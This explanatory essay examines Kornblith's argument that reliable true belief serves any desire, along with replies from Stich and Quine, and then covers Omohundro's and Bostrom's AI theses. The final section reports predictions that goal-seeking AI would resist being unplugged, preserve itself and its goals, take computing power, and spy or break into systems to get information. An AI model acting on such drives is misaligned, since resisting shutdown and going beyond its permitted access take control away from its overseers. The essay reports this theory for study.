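# The argument that reliable true belief serves any desire, in epistemology and in AI theory

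## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and belief. One of its open questions is why anyone should want true beliefs. Curious people may want them because they enjoy knowing things, but suppose someone wants money and a quiet life and doesn't value truth for its own sake. Does she still have a reason to care whether her beliefs are true? The American philosopher Hilary Kornblith argued in 1993 that she does, because she needs true beliefs to get what she wants.

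In one sense she already takes her beliefs to be true. Anyone who believes the chemist is open takes that to be true, and it's hard to see how anyone could hold a belief while regarding it as false. The open questions are whether she should care how she forms her beliefs, and whether her ways of forming them tend to get things right.

### Belief and desire

Jay wants to avoid Sally, and he has just heard that she will be at a party this evening. Anyone who knows both things about him will predict that he stays away. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, an entry on mental states such as believing or wanting something to be so, uses this example to illustrate how people ordinarily explain one another's behavior. Neither the belief nor the desire would keep Jay away without the other. If he didn't know Sally would be there, he might well go, and if he didn't mind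 her company, he would have no reason to stay away.

Functionalists, philosophers who define a mental state by its causes and effects, made this everyday pattern part of the definition of belief and desire. On their account, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports it, someone who desires that P, and believes that doing Q will bring P about, will do Q, all else equal. The phrase "all else equal" allows for competing desires (Jay may have promised the host that he would come). Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, remarks that an account of this kind identifies desire by the role it plays alongside belief, whatever it feels like. "Desire" here therefore covers more than craving, and includes a dull intention to renew a passport.

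The encyclopedia's article *Belief* also states more carefully that a belief typically causes a person to behave in a way that would tend to satisfy her desires *if the belief were true*. Staying home keeps Jay away from Sally only if she really does go to the party. If she changes her plans and knocks on his door, the same belief will still have kept him at home, and he will see her when he wanted to avoid her.

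Some philosophers hold that judging something to be good, or judging that one is obliged to do it, can lead a person to act without any prior desire. Belief still guides action on this view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire, a person who desires something or judges it good is disposed to take whatever actions she believes are likely to bring it about.

### Credence and reliability

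People are rarely certain, and philosophers describe their uncertainty using *credences*, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities between 0 and 1. A woman who sees dark clouds might have a credence of 0.7 that it will rain before noon and take an umbrella. If her credence were 0.05, she would probably leave it at home.

A credence of 0.7 is neither true nor false, so it needs a different standard of success. One common measure assigns the claim 1 if it turns out true and 0 if it turns out false, then squares the difference between that number and the credence. Lower scores are better. A credence of 0.7 in rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Suppose it rains on 70% of mornings with the same clouds. Over many such mornings, someone who always holds 0.7 averages 0.21, and someone who always holds 0.2 averages 0.46. Someone who is always certain of rain averages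 0.30, so overconfidence worsens the score even of a person who is usually right. No other fixed credence scores better than 0.7 on those mornings. Kornblith (1993), in *Epistemic Normativity*, writes mostly about true beliefs, but he notes that accurate probabilities could stand in for them.

A way of forming beliefs is *reliable*, or truth-conducive, if most of the beliefs it produces are true. Reading a working clock is a reliable way to find out the time, and guessing from how hungry you are is an unreliable one. Because reliability is a property of the method, an unreliable method can still produce a true belief, as when someone happens to look at a stopped clock at the moment it shows the right time. A reliable method can also produce a false belief, as when someone reads a good clock that hasn't been reset after the clocks change.

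Judging a method is different from judging the person who uses it. Wrenn, in *Hypothetical and Categorical Epistemic Normativity*, retells William Alston's example of a man whose culture predicts the future from tea leaves and forbids anyone to question the practice. The man reads the leaves and concludes that next year's harvest will be small. His belief is unjustified, but blaming him for it seems silly, since he could hardly have done otherwise.

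Whether a method counts as reliable depends on where its reliability is measured. Alvin Goldman, who based a theory of justified belief on reliability, considered judging a method by its record in the actual world or by its record in worlds that fit what we ordinarily presume about our own. Kornblith reports that Goldman thought the second standard was closer to our ordinary concept of justification. For a person who wants to know whether a method will help her get what she wants, the relevant environment is the one in which she will act.

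### Norms and imperatives

To call a belief unjustified is to judge it by a standard. Côté-Bouchard, in *Two Types of Epistemic Instrumentalism*, describes norms as claims about when a behaviour counts as permitted or required, good or bad. *Epistemic norms* concern beliefs as beliefs, and the standard example is "believe what your evidence supports". Many things people care about, such as whether they want to know something, have no bearing on whether a belief meets these norms. Côté-Bouchard adapts a case from the philosopher Thomas Kelly in which Max has missed the last episode of his favourite series and badly wants to watch it unspoiled. A colleague comes in shouting that character X dies, just as he had predicted. Max would much rather not know, but he now has excellent evidence that X dies, so by epistemic norms he is right to believe it.

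What epistemic norms require is a separate question from why anyone should comply with them, and much of the confusion in this area comes from conflating the two. The same distinction applies in morality and law. A utilitarian may hold that right actions are those that produce the most happiness without saying why a given person should do what is right. A statute can apply to every adult in a country even if some adult has no good reason to obey it on a particular occasion.

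Philosophers call an instruction a *hypothetical imperative* if it applies to you only when you have a certain aim, and a *categorical imperative* if it applies whatever your aims are. Wrenn's example of a hypothetical imperative is that those who wish to lose weight ought to exercise more and eat less, which doesn't apply to someone content with her weight. The duty to respect other people's rights is a plausible categorical imperative, since it applies even to a thief who doesn't care about property rights.

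You can use a hypothetical imperative to assess someone even if it gives them no reason to act. Blackjack players have a rule that, to maximise your winnings, you should double your bet when you hold 11 and the dealer shows a 6. Wrenn imagines a player called Jeff who does this while trying to lose money. By the rule, Jeff has made a good bet, but he has no reason to be pleased about it, and the rule gave him no reason to make it. Someone indifferent to truth might say the same about epistemic norms. She can agree that her belief is unjustified, as Jeff can agree that his bet was good, and still ask why she should care.

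*Epistemic instrumentalism*, the view that epistemic norms have their authority because following them serves our goals, is an attempt to answer her. Côté-Bouchard points out that the same label often covers a separate claim about the content of the norms, that being epistemically rational just is taking the means to epistemic ends such as believing truths. A person can accept either claim without the other. Kornblith is concerned with authority, and he counts every goal a person has, however remote from inquiry. Opponents of instrumentalism think that merely having a mind obliges a person to have justified beliefs. For them epistemic norms are categorical, so the norms apply to her even though she is indifferent to truth.

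### Quine's engineer

These questions are most pressing for naturalists. *Naturalized epistemology* (Brown and Luper, 2010) defines naturalism as the view that the world contains only natural phenomena and that the methods of the sciences are the right ones for learning about it. The American philosopher W. V. Quine introduced the phrase "naturalized epistemology" in a 1969 essay, where he proposed studying knowledge like any other natural process. Light of various frequencies reaches a human being, who eventually produces a description of the three-dimensional world and its history. Quine thought psychology should explain how the person gets from the light to the description.

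Critics replied that psychology can describe how people form beliefs but can't show which ones are justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism in Epistemology* treats Jaegwon Kim's version of this objection as the best known. Kim thought that a theory without any notion of justification is no longer epistemology.

Quine answered in a 1986 reply to the philosopher Morton White. "For me normative epistemology is a branch of engineering," he wrote; it is "the technology of truth-seeking", or, more cautiously, of prediction. An engineer uses ordinary physics to tell people how they ought to build things. Similarly, a naturalist can use mathematics to expose the gambler's fallacy (the idea that a run of losses makes a win more likely) and psychology to expose wishful thinking. Quine added that the normative "becomes descriptive when the terminal parameter is expressed". The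 terminal parameter is the end one is trying to reach. Once that end is named, "you ought to use this method" means much the same as "this method reaches that end better than the others do", which science can check.

Wrenn's *Epistemology as Engineering?* (2006) gives an example of an experimental result becoming advice about what to believe, with no help from any special philosophical faculty. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood flow in the brain, yet neuroscientists use it to draw conclusions about information processing, which neurons carry out with electrical signals. In 2001 Logothetis and colleagues published simultaneous measurements of both. Blood flow correlated with the input a brain area receives and the processing inside it, but not with the signals the area sends out. Researchers therefore have grounds to trust the scanner about where a signal arrives and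 to distrust it about where a signal leaves.

That seems a good reply to Kim as far as it goes. Causal facts make something a good or bad means to an end. Wrenn observes that hammers make bad aircraft wings, and would do so even if nobody ever tried to use them that way. But knowing which bridge will carry lorries does not show that the bridge is worth building. Likewise, the advice about fMRI is good for people who want to know about brains, and Quine himself said that ultimate value was not at issue.

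Kornblith questioned Quine on this point. "But how is it that truth acquires this status as our goal", he asked, and so gives force to advice about how to reach it? Quine might have meant only that many people want the truth, in which case the advice is for them and others can ignore it. Or there might be some deeper fact about true belief that gives us a reason to pursue it. Kornblith thought the choice between these answers urgent because even philosophers sympathetic to naturalism disagreed about the goal. Some wanted to replace truth with biological fitness, and Stephen Stich wanted to replace it with whatever else the person values.

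McGrath, in *Kornblith on Epistemic Normativity*, illustrates the gap with a perverse case in which *false* belief is the terminal parameter. The engineering would then go ahead as before, presumably with soothsayers among the recommended sources. Wrenn makes a similar point by comparing advice on how to get the most out of dinner with advice on how to get the most out of heroin. Both may be sound about means, but many would say only the first serves a goal worth having.

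Philosophers who aren't committed to naturalism can stop explaining sooner. Roderick Chisholm, for instance, held that there are basic principles of evidence that nothing more fundamental explains. Naturalists tend to find this unsatisfying because they want to know how such principles fit into the world that science describes. Papineau (1999) sets out what naturalists would have to explain under the alternatives. If people ought to seek truth because it is morally valuable, naturalists must explain how moral value can exist in a natural world. If people ought to seek truth because they want it, the problem is less obvious, but naturalists must still explain how "you ought to do X" follows from "you want Y" and "X is necessary for Y".

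McGrath also compares the question of why one should want true beliefs with the old question of why one should be moral. Moral people do a great deal of good to others, which is a weighty moral reason to be moral. It is much less clear what a purely epistemic reason for wanting true beliefs would be. He concludes that the reason has to come from outside epistemology, and desire is an obvious place to look.

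### Final and instrumental goals

A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it wants as a means to something else. Pleasure is the usual example of a final goal, and money is the usual example of an instrumental one. A goal can also be both, as when a birdwatcher wants to know which warbler is singing because she likes knowing and because she is writing a field guide.

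Curious people want truth for its own sake, as a final goal. The woman who wants money and a quiet life does not, so if her own desires give her a reason to care about truth, it must be useful to her as a means. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later reasoned similarly about machines, and predicted that advanced AI systems with almost any final goal would seek better cognition and more information. They were predicting what such systems will do, whereas Kornblith was asking what people have reason to do.

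## Kornblith's argument, step by step

In his *Synthese* paper, Kornblith turns to desire only after ruling out other answers to the question he put to Quine. He required any account of epistemic norms to explain why you should care when someone tells you that a belief of yours is unjustified, since that criticism gives you a reason to give the belief up. He thought every epistemologist, naturalist or not, owed such an explanation. One answer he found unpromising was that the norms are divine commands.

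### Meanings, stipulated ends and shared goals

Perhaps the meaning of "justified" is enough to settle the matter. Kornblith found this answer implicit in Goldman's 1986 book *Epistemology and Cognition*. Goldman claims there that to call a belief justified is to call it good in some way, and that, roughly, a belief is justified if a truth-conducive process produced it. If both claims are true by definition, then it is also true by definition that beliefs produced by truth-conducive processes are good in some way, and anyone who denies this has misunderstood the word.

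Kornblith took his objection from Stich's *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990). It concerns another culture whose terms of praise for beliefs embody a different standard from ours. Each culture reasons in the ways its own terms commend, and knowing what the terms mean wouldn't help someone choose between the two ways of reasoning. Goldman suggested that if other languages do contain other standards, we might add them to our own. Stich replied in *Evaluating Cognitive Strategies* (1991) that learning to apply a standard is different from caring about it. With training he could grade beliefs by how well they agree with some culture's venerated text, but he wouldn't value the beliefs that got high grades.

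Goldman was also open to revising the ordinary concept of justification, for example by judging methods on their reliability in the actual world. Kornblith thought that Goldman had thereby conceded Stich's point. No rival concept is preferable by the standard of our ordinary one, so any reason to prefer a rival must come from elsewhere. Goldman later treated the meanings of words as something for psychologists to discover by experiment. Kornblith replied that however we find out what "justified" means, we can still ask why we should want justified beliefs. McGrath adds that a sceptic could accept that "justified" implies "good" and conclude that no beliefs are justified.

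Another answer is to stipulate an end. Quine could evaluate methods by whether they lead to truth, someone else could evaluate them by whether they promote biological fitness, and each set of norms would interest whoever cared about its end. Kornblith didn't think this absurd, since so many people do care about truth. But philosophers argue over whether to aim at truth alone, at truth balanced against speed and comprehensiveness, or at fitness. Kornblith objected that they believe they disagree, and they wouldn't be disagreeing if each had merely stipulated an end.

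He offered what he considered a better version of the view, in which the parties might be arguing about which goals make sense of some activity. For many epistemologists, that activity is science. Someone who says that scientists seek truth really does disagree with someone who says that they seek only successful prediction. But norms derived this way still apply only to people who value science. Many epistemologists want to say that those who don't value it ought to, and this account gives them no grounds for that claim.

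An end that every human being already has would close that gap, but Kornblith doubted that there is one. He wrote that "Human beings are a very diverse lot" and that "some of us are quite strange." A referee for the journal proposed that science could rest on the universal appeal of technology and the control of nature. Kornblith answered that some people sincerely think little of technological achievement and regard the wish to control nature as perverse. He didn't share their values, but a norm meant for everyone has to apply to them too.

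### Stich's pragmatism

Stich's proposal does not require finding a shared goal, because the standard is each person's own values. Kornblith used it mainly as a contrast to his own view, but it is worth considering on Stich's own terms.

Stich came to the subject through psychologists such as Richard Nisbett, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, whose experiments seemed to show bright people reasoning badly even when they were under no pressure. He wanted to know how to help people reason better, so he had to know what "better" means. In his précis of *The Fragmentation of Reason*, Stich (1991) asks the reader to imagine a Genie who offers to change how our minds form and update beliefs. One change would give us more justified beliefs and fewer unjustified ones, and another would give us more true beliefs and fewer false ones. Stich claims that most of us won't find either especially tempting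 once we clearly understand the offers.

Stich's reason concerns what makes a belief true. If beliefs are brain states, they can be true or false only given some way of pairing brain states with claims about the world, which Stich calls an interpretation function. The function we use depends on intricate causal links between our concepts and things. It pairs the belief we express with "Thales drank water" with the claim that Thales drank H2O. Another function could pair the same belief with the claim that he drank either H2O or XYZ, an imaginary liquid that is just like water on the surface but chemically different. Stich calls the belief TRUE* if Thales drank either one. There are endlessly many such functions, each with its own version of truth, and he thinks we use ours largely because of an accident of culture and history. He therefore asks why we should value truth over the other versions.

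Stich uses the story of Harry, whose plane will crash, to answer the objection that true beliefs are more useful. Wrenn (2010) gives the details in *True Belief is not Instrumentally Valuable*. The plane leaves at 7:45. If Harry believes that, he will board it and die, and if he believes that it leaves at 8:45, he will miss it and live. Another pairing could match ours everywhere except that it swaps those two beliefs. Nearly every belief that is true under our pairing is also true under the swapped one, but the belief that saves Harry's life is true only under the swapped one. Harry therefore does slightly better with beliefs that are true in this other sense. Stich concludes that anyone who recommends truth as a means must show that it is more useful than all its rivals, not just more useful than falsehood.

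Wrenn thinks this asks too much, since a moped may be a good way of getting to work even if better ways exist. Harry's case is also weak as practical advice, because nobody could pick out the helpful pairing without already knowing about the crash. Stich's position doesn't depend on Harry's case, though, because he also argues that our notion of truth applies only to minds built much like our own. A mind could store and process information so differently that our pairing would assign its states no content, which would make them neither true nor false. Such a mind might still be very good at getting its owner what she wants. Someone who insisted on having true beliefs would have to turn one down, and Stich calls that attitude conservative.

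In place of truth he proposes expected value. To compare two cognitive systems, you work out what outcomes each might lead to and how probable they are. You multiply each probability by a number for how much the person values that outcome for its own sake, and add up the results. For a system S and possible outcomes o:

Expected value of S = Σ P(o | S) × V(o)

The values are things like health, happiness and the well-being of one's children. If Smith uses the system, they are Smith's values, so it is obvious why Smith should care about the result. Stich wrote that in practical decisions about how to reason, he didn't much care what Yoruba norms or modern American norms recommended. He wanted to know which decision was most likely to bring about what he valued.

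It follows that the best system for one person may be a poor one for another. Stich accepted this relativism. In *Questioning Stephen Stich's Epistemic Pragmatism*, Labinaz (2016) distinguishes Stich's claim that people reason in significantly different ways from his claim that several of those ways may be equally appropriate. Nisbett and his colleagues later gathered evidence for the first claim. In their experiments, Westerners tended to detach an object from its setting and apply rules about its category, while East Asians attended more to the setting and to relationships within it. As Labinaz points out, such differences don't show that the strategies are equally good.

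If Stich is right, the consequences extend well beyond epistemology. In his reply, Barry Loewer lists some views that would come into doubt, including the views that scientists ought to look for true theories and that reasoning ought to preserve truth. Presumably we should also, as far as we can, stop pursuing truth and pursue whatever kind of belief is really valuable to us.

### Choosing a toaster

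Kornblith first objects that Stich has changed the subject. We ordinarily think a belief can be bad by epistemic standards and good by others. If I could secure world peace by some epistemic impropriety, such as talking myself into a belief against the evidence, it would surely be worth doing. On Stich's account, it is contradictory to call this both epistemically improper and worth doing, because epistemic evaluation already counts everything I value, including peace. An evaluation also isn't epistemic just because it applies to beliefs, since we can evaluate beliefs for their beauty too.

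McGrath suspects that Stich would happily agree that his standard isn't epistemic and say that it serves people better than any epistemic standard does. Kornblith's more ambitious objection is that Stich's standard fails at its own purpose, getting people what they value.

Suppose I am choosing between two toasters. I work out the consequences of buying each, decide how much I value those consequences, and calculate each toaster's expected value. I should buy the one with the higher value. But the result matters only if my beliefs about the toasters and about what I value are true, and my arithmetic is correct. Stich's own method for comparing cognitive systems has the same structure, so it has the same requirements.

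Suppose that we are, in Kornblith's phrase, "terribly simple folk" who care only about happiness. Stich would have us adopt a cognitive system that favours happiness. Kornblith assumes that its beliefs will differ from those of a truth-conducive system and will mostly be false, since otherwise Stich wouldn't be recommending anything new. We use this system to choose a toaster. When we ask what each toaster will do, we arrive at whatever we would be happiest to believe. We may conclude that the cheap one browns bread evenly, when in fact it burns everything. When we ask what we value, we get a flattering answer, and when we ask which purchase will serve us best overall, we get the answer we would most enjoy. We end up with burnt toast, so the system designed for happiness has chosen badly even when judged by happiness alone.

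A belief can affect happiness both by being pleasant to hold and by leading to an action that turns out well or badly. The system Kornblith describes counts only the pleasure of holding the belief. McGrath rejects the assumption that Stich's system must produce mostly false beliefs, and Selim Berker points out in *The Value of True Belief* (2011) that a system that really promoted happiness would also count the burnt toast.

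Kornblith adds in a note that the same problem affects the choice of cognitive system. Someone whose cognitive system is still truth-conducive might correctly work out that another would suit her. Once she has switched, she will judge cognitive systems no more reliably than she judges toasters. If her circumstances change so that the new system serves her badly, she will have no reliable way to find this out, even if she re-examines her decision.

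A referee reminded Kornblith that Stich would deny that cost-benefit reasoning needs *truths*, as opposed to beliefs with some related property. Kornblith left this argument unanswered, saying that he couldn't do justice to it in the paper and would like to see how Stich would reconstruct cost-benefit analysis without truth. A remark by the philosopher Gilbert Harman suggests why this might be hard. Harman said that Stich's argument against caring whether our beliefs are true can easily become an argument against caring whether our desires come true, and he left the details as an exercise. Stich reported that he had tried and failed to supply them. He imagined a Genie who changes our desires so that the world as it is satisfies more of them, and found the offer unattractive. But there is another way to fill in the details. An interpretation function that pairs beliefs with their truth conditions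 presumably also pairs desires with their satisfaction conditions. If the choice of pairing is an accident for beliefs, it seems equally an accident for desires. Stich would then have as much trouble saying what Smith wants as saying what is true.

### The premises

Kornblith thinks the toaster story gives him an account of his own. The steps of his argument are set out in order below. He doesn't number them, and the names are not his.

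1. *Desires.* Everyone values something. "Since everyone values something or other, this condition is universally met."
2. *The guidance premise.* People choose by their beliefs about their options, the consequences and their own values. Of the steps in buying a toaster, Kornblith writes: "In doing all of this, I make use of my cognitive system."
3. *The accuracy premise.* Choices guided by accurate beliefs serve a person's desires better, so "whatever we care about, we need these evaluations to be done accurately".
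4. *The generality step.* Since this holds for any desire, a person needs ways of forming beliefs that are reliable in general: "what this requires is that our cognitive systems be accurate".
5. *The normative step.* What a person's desires call for, she has a reason to care about. Kornblith starts from the principle that "having a desire for something gives one a reason to care about it".

Kornblith concludes that everyone has a reason to judge ways of forming beliefs by whether they lead to truth: "We should thus adopt a method of cognitive evaluation which endorses truth-conducive processes."

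The premise about desires requires only that a person want something, and it doesn't matter what. A miser, a monk and someone who despises science all meet this condition, and only a being with no desires would fail it. The guidance premise adds a condition on how the being acts. In McGrath's wording, the being must use beliefs in weighing costs and benefits, which excludes a creature that acts only by reflex.

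The generality step extends the claim from choosing a toaster to pursuing any goal, and from the few beliefs that enter directly into a choice to belief in general. The reason McGrath supplies for the second extension is that the beliefs that settle a purchase depend on a vast number of others. Someone who thinks that a toaster will last ten years may be relying on beliefs about the maker, the honesty of reviewers and how her family treats appliances. If she wants the final belief to be true, she should want the earlier ones to be true as well. Kornblith cites no experiment or survey for the generality step. Berker finds this odd in a naturalist, though he adds that scientific results could hardly help, since the conclusion is supposed to hold whatever the contingent facts are.

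To get from the accuracy of particular choices to a conclusion about how to evaluate minds, Kornblith argues that the standards by which we judge our cognitive systems must be insulated from our other concerns, because we use those systems to serve all of those concerns. A man who wants to be thinner has a good reason to want an accurate bathroom scale. If he let that wish influence how he set the scale, its readings would be more pleasant but useless for losing weight. In the same way, someone who wants happiness above all should still judge her ways of forming beliefs by whether they lead to truth.

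This explains how truth can be the standard in epistemology without being valuable for its own sake. Berker compares this to calling a decision "financially wise". We judge such a decision by whether it makes money, although money isn't an end in itself. Likewise, on Kornblith's account, we judge beliefs epistemically by reference to truth, and we have reason to make such judgements because they help us get other things.

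### How far the conclusion reaches

Kornblith claims that truth is "pre-eminent" in epistemic evaluation, but says he hasn't shown that it is the only standard. He says making choices may also require other qualities, such as speed, since a system that evaluated every option perfectly but couldn't finish in time to act would have little value. He leaves open which qualities besides speed matter, and thinks philosophers are arguing about this when they propose standards besides truth.

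The conclusion also does not depend on certainty. A shopper rarely knows that a toaster will break within a year, and may need only a credence that matches how often such toasters do. Kornblith says briefly that replacing true beliefs with accurate probabilities will not help Stich. The toaster example seems to work with probabilities too, since a system built to please the shopper would give her pleasant probabilities rather than accurate ones.

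Kornblith arrives at a norm that is universal but not categorical. It has the form "if you value anything, then care about truth", and everyone values something. Nobody can escape it by saying that she isn't interested in science or truth, so it gives him most of what people want from a categorical norm. It also avoids Stich's relativism, because the same standard applies to everyone, however different their values. But its authority still comes from people's desires, whereas on a categorical account truth would have value in itself and everyone would be required to recognise that value. Kornblith said he wouldn't be hostile to such an account but didn't see how to give it substance.

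Kornblith also considered grounding the norms in intellectual virtue or responsibility, as he had tried to do in 1983. By 1993 he could see no way to develop this approach without relying on the instrumental account, though he allowed that others might have an independent theory of epistemic value.

### Later versions

Kornblith restated the argument in his 2002 book *Knowledge and Its Place in Nature*. In a passage that Labinaz quotes, he asks about Goldman's theory, in almost the same words, the question he had put to Quine in 1993. Labinaz groups the book with the work of Stich and Goldman because all three philosophers want to assess ways of reasoning by their consequences, though they disagree about which consequences count.

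Kornblith's later papers move away from desire. McGrath traces the change, beginning with the 2008 paper "Knowledge Needs No Justification", in which Kornblith separates knowledge from justification. On this account, to be justified is, roughly, to do one's reasonable best to meet certain objective standards, and a person can do her best without meeting them or meet them without trying. What counts as one's best depends partly on our practices of asking for and giving justifications, so it is to some extent up to us. McGrath doubts that the 1993 argument was about justification in this sense, because Kornblith was then defending standards of truth-conduciveness, which a person can fail to meet however hard she tries.

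In 2015 Kornblith was sympathetic to the view that epistemologists could do without talk of reasons and keep only belief and knowledge. He did not adopt it, and held that psychological facts must settle how large a part talk of reasons should play. This differs considerably from his approach in a paper where he tried to explain why criticism of a belief gives its holder a reason to drop it.

The sharpest contrast is in Kornblith's 2021 discussion of animal knowledge. He asks how reliable an animal's psychological processes must be to produce knowledge, and answers that they must be reliable enough for the species to survive in its environment. "It is a standard set by nature," he writes, and he denies that we impose it because we care about having beliefs that reliable. McGrath notes that Kornblith doesn't cite the 1993 paper as a possible explanation of the standard's authority. She also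 wonders whether nature sets one standard or several, perhaps a demanding one for perception and a laxer one for moral or religious belief.

A standard set by survival needn't match one set by desire. Members of a species might be reliable enough to keep reproducing and still be wrong about most of what would make them happy. McGrath therefore thinks that the 1993 question still arises after the change of view. Even if nature fixes what counts as knowledge, a person can ask whether to care about meeting that standard, just as she can with the standards of fashion, which she didn't choose either. If some of nature's standards didn't serve her goals, she might do better to give them less influence over how she forms her beliefs.

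## Omohundro's and Bostrom's argument, and the premise it shares with Kornblith's

Stich's Genie offered to change how a person forms beliefs, which people can do for themselves only slowly and in part. A computer program that can edit its own code could replace one way of forming beliefs with another. Stich and Kornblith asked which way of forming beliefs a person should prefer, while Stephen Omohundro asked which changes such a program would make to itself.

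### Why a chess robot would improve itself

In *The Basic AI Drives*, posted online in 2007 and published in 2008, Omohundro (2007) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. He expects systems that seek goals to model their own workings and improve themselves. He then argues that systems able to improve themselves will clarify their goals and act more and more like the rational agents of economic theory. He goes on to predict that they will protect themselves and acquire resources.

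Omohundro's running example is a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as it can against good players. He expects it to steal computing power and resist being unplugged. Those predictions made the argument well known, but the part about belief comes earlier.

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a ten-minute presentation of the paper, Omohundro (2009) defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. He says he doesn't care what the goal is, or whether engineers built the system from neural networks or theorem provers. Once the system is powerful enough, it can also change its own software and hardware. A better search algorithm or a faster way of learning helps a game-playing robot in every later game, whereas a clever move helps it win only one.

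Suppose the robot forgoes 200 wins to rewrite its search routine, and the new routine then brings it one extra win a day. It makes up the loss after 200 days and is ahead from then on. A robot that its owners will scrap in a month would win more by continuing to play. So the case for self-improvement depends on how far into the future the goal extends as well as on what the goal is.

Changing its own code is also risky for the robot, because a small mistake that altered its goal would, judged by its present goal, spoil everything it did afterwards. Omohundro concludes that almost every such system will have a strong tendency to study itself in detail before changing anything. It will also need to know exactly what its goal is, which may be hard to find out if the designers left the goal buried in a complicated algorithm. Later versions will modify themselves too, and they will serve the present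 goal only if the present version has made it clear.

### From self-improvement to expected utility

To say what counts as an improvement, Omohundro turned to economics. A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome according to how desirable it is. It tells a robot that values both chess and checkers how to weigh a game of one against a game of the other. An agent that maximises expected utility scores each available action with the sum that Stich used to compare cognitive systems, and takes the action with the highest score:

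Expected utility of action a = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here P is the agent's credences about what each action would lead to, and U is the utilities of the outcomes. In later work Omohundro stresses that a rational agent keeps its goals, which are in U, separate from its model of the world, which is in P. An engineer could replace the chess goal with a checkers goal without changing the robot's beliefs about tournaments, electricity and its opponents.

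He expects systems to approach this ideal because of the expected utility theorem. As he states it, an agent must behave as if it maximises expected utility, with credences that it updates by the rules of probability, or else others can exploit it, so that it loses resources and gets nothing it values in return. Omohundro's simplest case is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Whichever city he is in, he prefers another, so he drives in circles and uses up his time and fuel.

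Credences can also make an agent exploitable. Someone might have a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it won't, which breaks the rule that the two must add up to 1. A bookmaker offers her two tickets for 55p each, one that pays £1 if it rains and one that pays £1 if it doesn't. Her credences make each ticket worth 60p to her, so she buys both. She spends £1.10 and gets back £1 whatever the weather. Philosophers call such a set of bets a *Dutch book*.

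Omohundro had already used the exploitation argument in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007). He thinks markets and natural selection push agents towards rationality in this way, but only where a competitor is exploiting a weakness. A system that can inspect its own design will look for weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet. His *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes any irrationality in a system as an opportunity for self-improvement. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, calls the resulting argument "surprisingly simple". A critical review, *AI prediction case study 5*, identifies the move to a utility function as a key assumption.

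Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't establish that the system will have accurate beliefs. Someone in the Atacama Desert with a credence of 0.9 in rain tomorrow and 0.1 in a dry day is coherent, because her credences add up to 1. No bookmaker can construct a set of bets that she is certain to lose money on overall, although one who knows the local climate can expect to profit from her. Maximising expected utility means doing what is best according to one's own credences, so she could follow the rule exactly and keep buying umbrellas she doesn't need.

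Omohundro states the missing condition in his later work. When the probabilities a system starts with match the real chances in its environment, he says, maximising expected utility is the best possible way to do its task. Otherwise, the system takes whatever action looks best by its own beliefs, which may be a poor way of reaching its goal. This is the accuracy premise. Kornblith made the same point when he argued that a sum of expected values is useful to someone shopping for a toaster only if their beliefs about the toasters are true.

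Omohundro also relies on the premise when he lists information among the things systems will try to acquire, by trading, spying, breaking into other systems or building better sensors. An agent has reason to acquire information only if it expects to choose better once it knows more. The chess robot, for instance, would seek money for chess books and tutors.

How much a system should know depends on the task and on the cost of computing. Omohundro imagines a world that is a single line, with a reward at the left end and a punishment at the right. A system that always moves left does as well there as any system could, and it needs no beliefs. In harder environments, and with cheaper computing, a system does better if it can react to its senses, then if it can learn, and eventually if it can build models of its surroundings and reason with them. He expects those models to become more accurate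 as experience and computing power grow. He also holds that a rational system will divide its resources so that the same small increase for any part would add equal expected utility. A fact is therefore worth storing in memory only if it contributes as much as anything else could in the same space.

### Bostrom's two theses

Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) builds on Omohundro's papers and divides the reasoning into two theses. The *orthogonality thesis* is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A machine could be far more intelligent than any human and care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. Bostrom allows for exceptions, such as a mind that urgently wants to be stupid, which might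 not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom deliberately defines intelligence without requiring that an agent's goals be reasonable. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way except when they will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no position, because the man could still be excellent at getting what he wants, and that is enough to predict what he will do.

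The orthogonality thesis makes an intelligent machine's behaviour harder to predict, since an observer can't assume that it will share human ends. Kornblith faced a similar difficulty with people. Bostrom notes that the intentions of competent designers are a guide to the goals of a machine they built, and that a machine made by copying a human brain may have inherited human motives. An observer who has neither kind of information can still ask which means would be useful for many different ends.

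According to Bostrom's *instrumental convergence thesis*, some instrumental goals are convergent, meaning that attaining them would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations. He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His candidates are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources.

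Within this definition, Bostrom moves from a claim about usefulness to a claim about behaviour. He connects them through intelligence, since a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise what would serve its goals and to act on it. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological tug that willpower might resist. He points out that most people have a good instrumental reason to file their tax returns, but nobody would call that a drive.

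### What Bostrom says about cognition

Bostrom argues briefly that many types of intelligent agent can be expected to have cognitive enhancement as an instrumental goal. Improvements in rationality and intelligence tend to improve an agent's decisions, and better decisions make it more likely to achieve its final goals. For similar reasons, he says, agents will tend to value "many kinds of information". In a note he refers to the standard measure, the value of information, which is how much better an agent expects to do by choosing with a piece of information than without it.

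Bostrom spends most of the rest of the discussion qualifying this. He begins with Dutch books, where he disagrees with Omohundro. He accepts that a clever bookmaker can exploit an agent with incoherent credences, but denies that this gives agents any strong general reason to remove all their incoherence. An agent that doesn't expect to meet such a bookmaker, or that refuses all bets, loses little by staying incoherent, and may gain by saving the effort of checking its beliefs.

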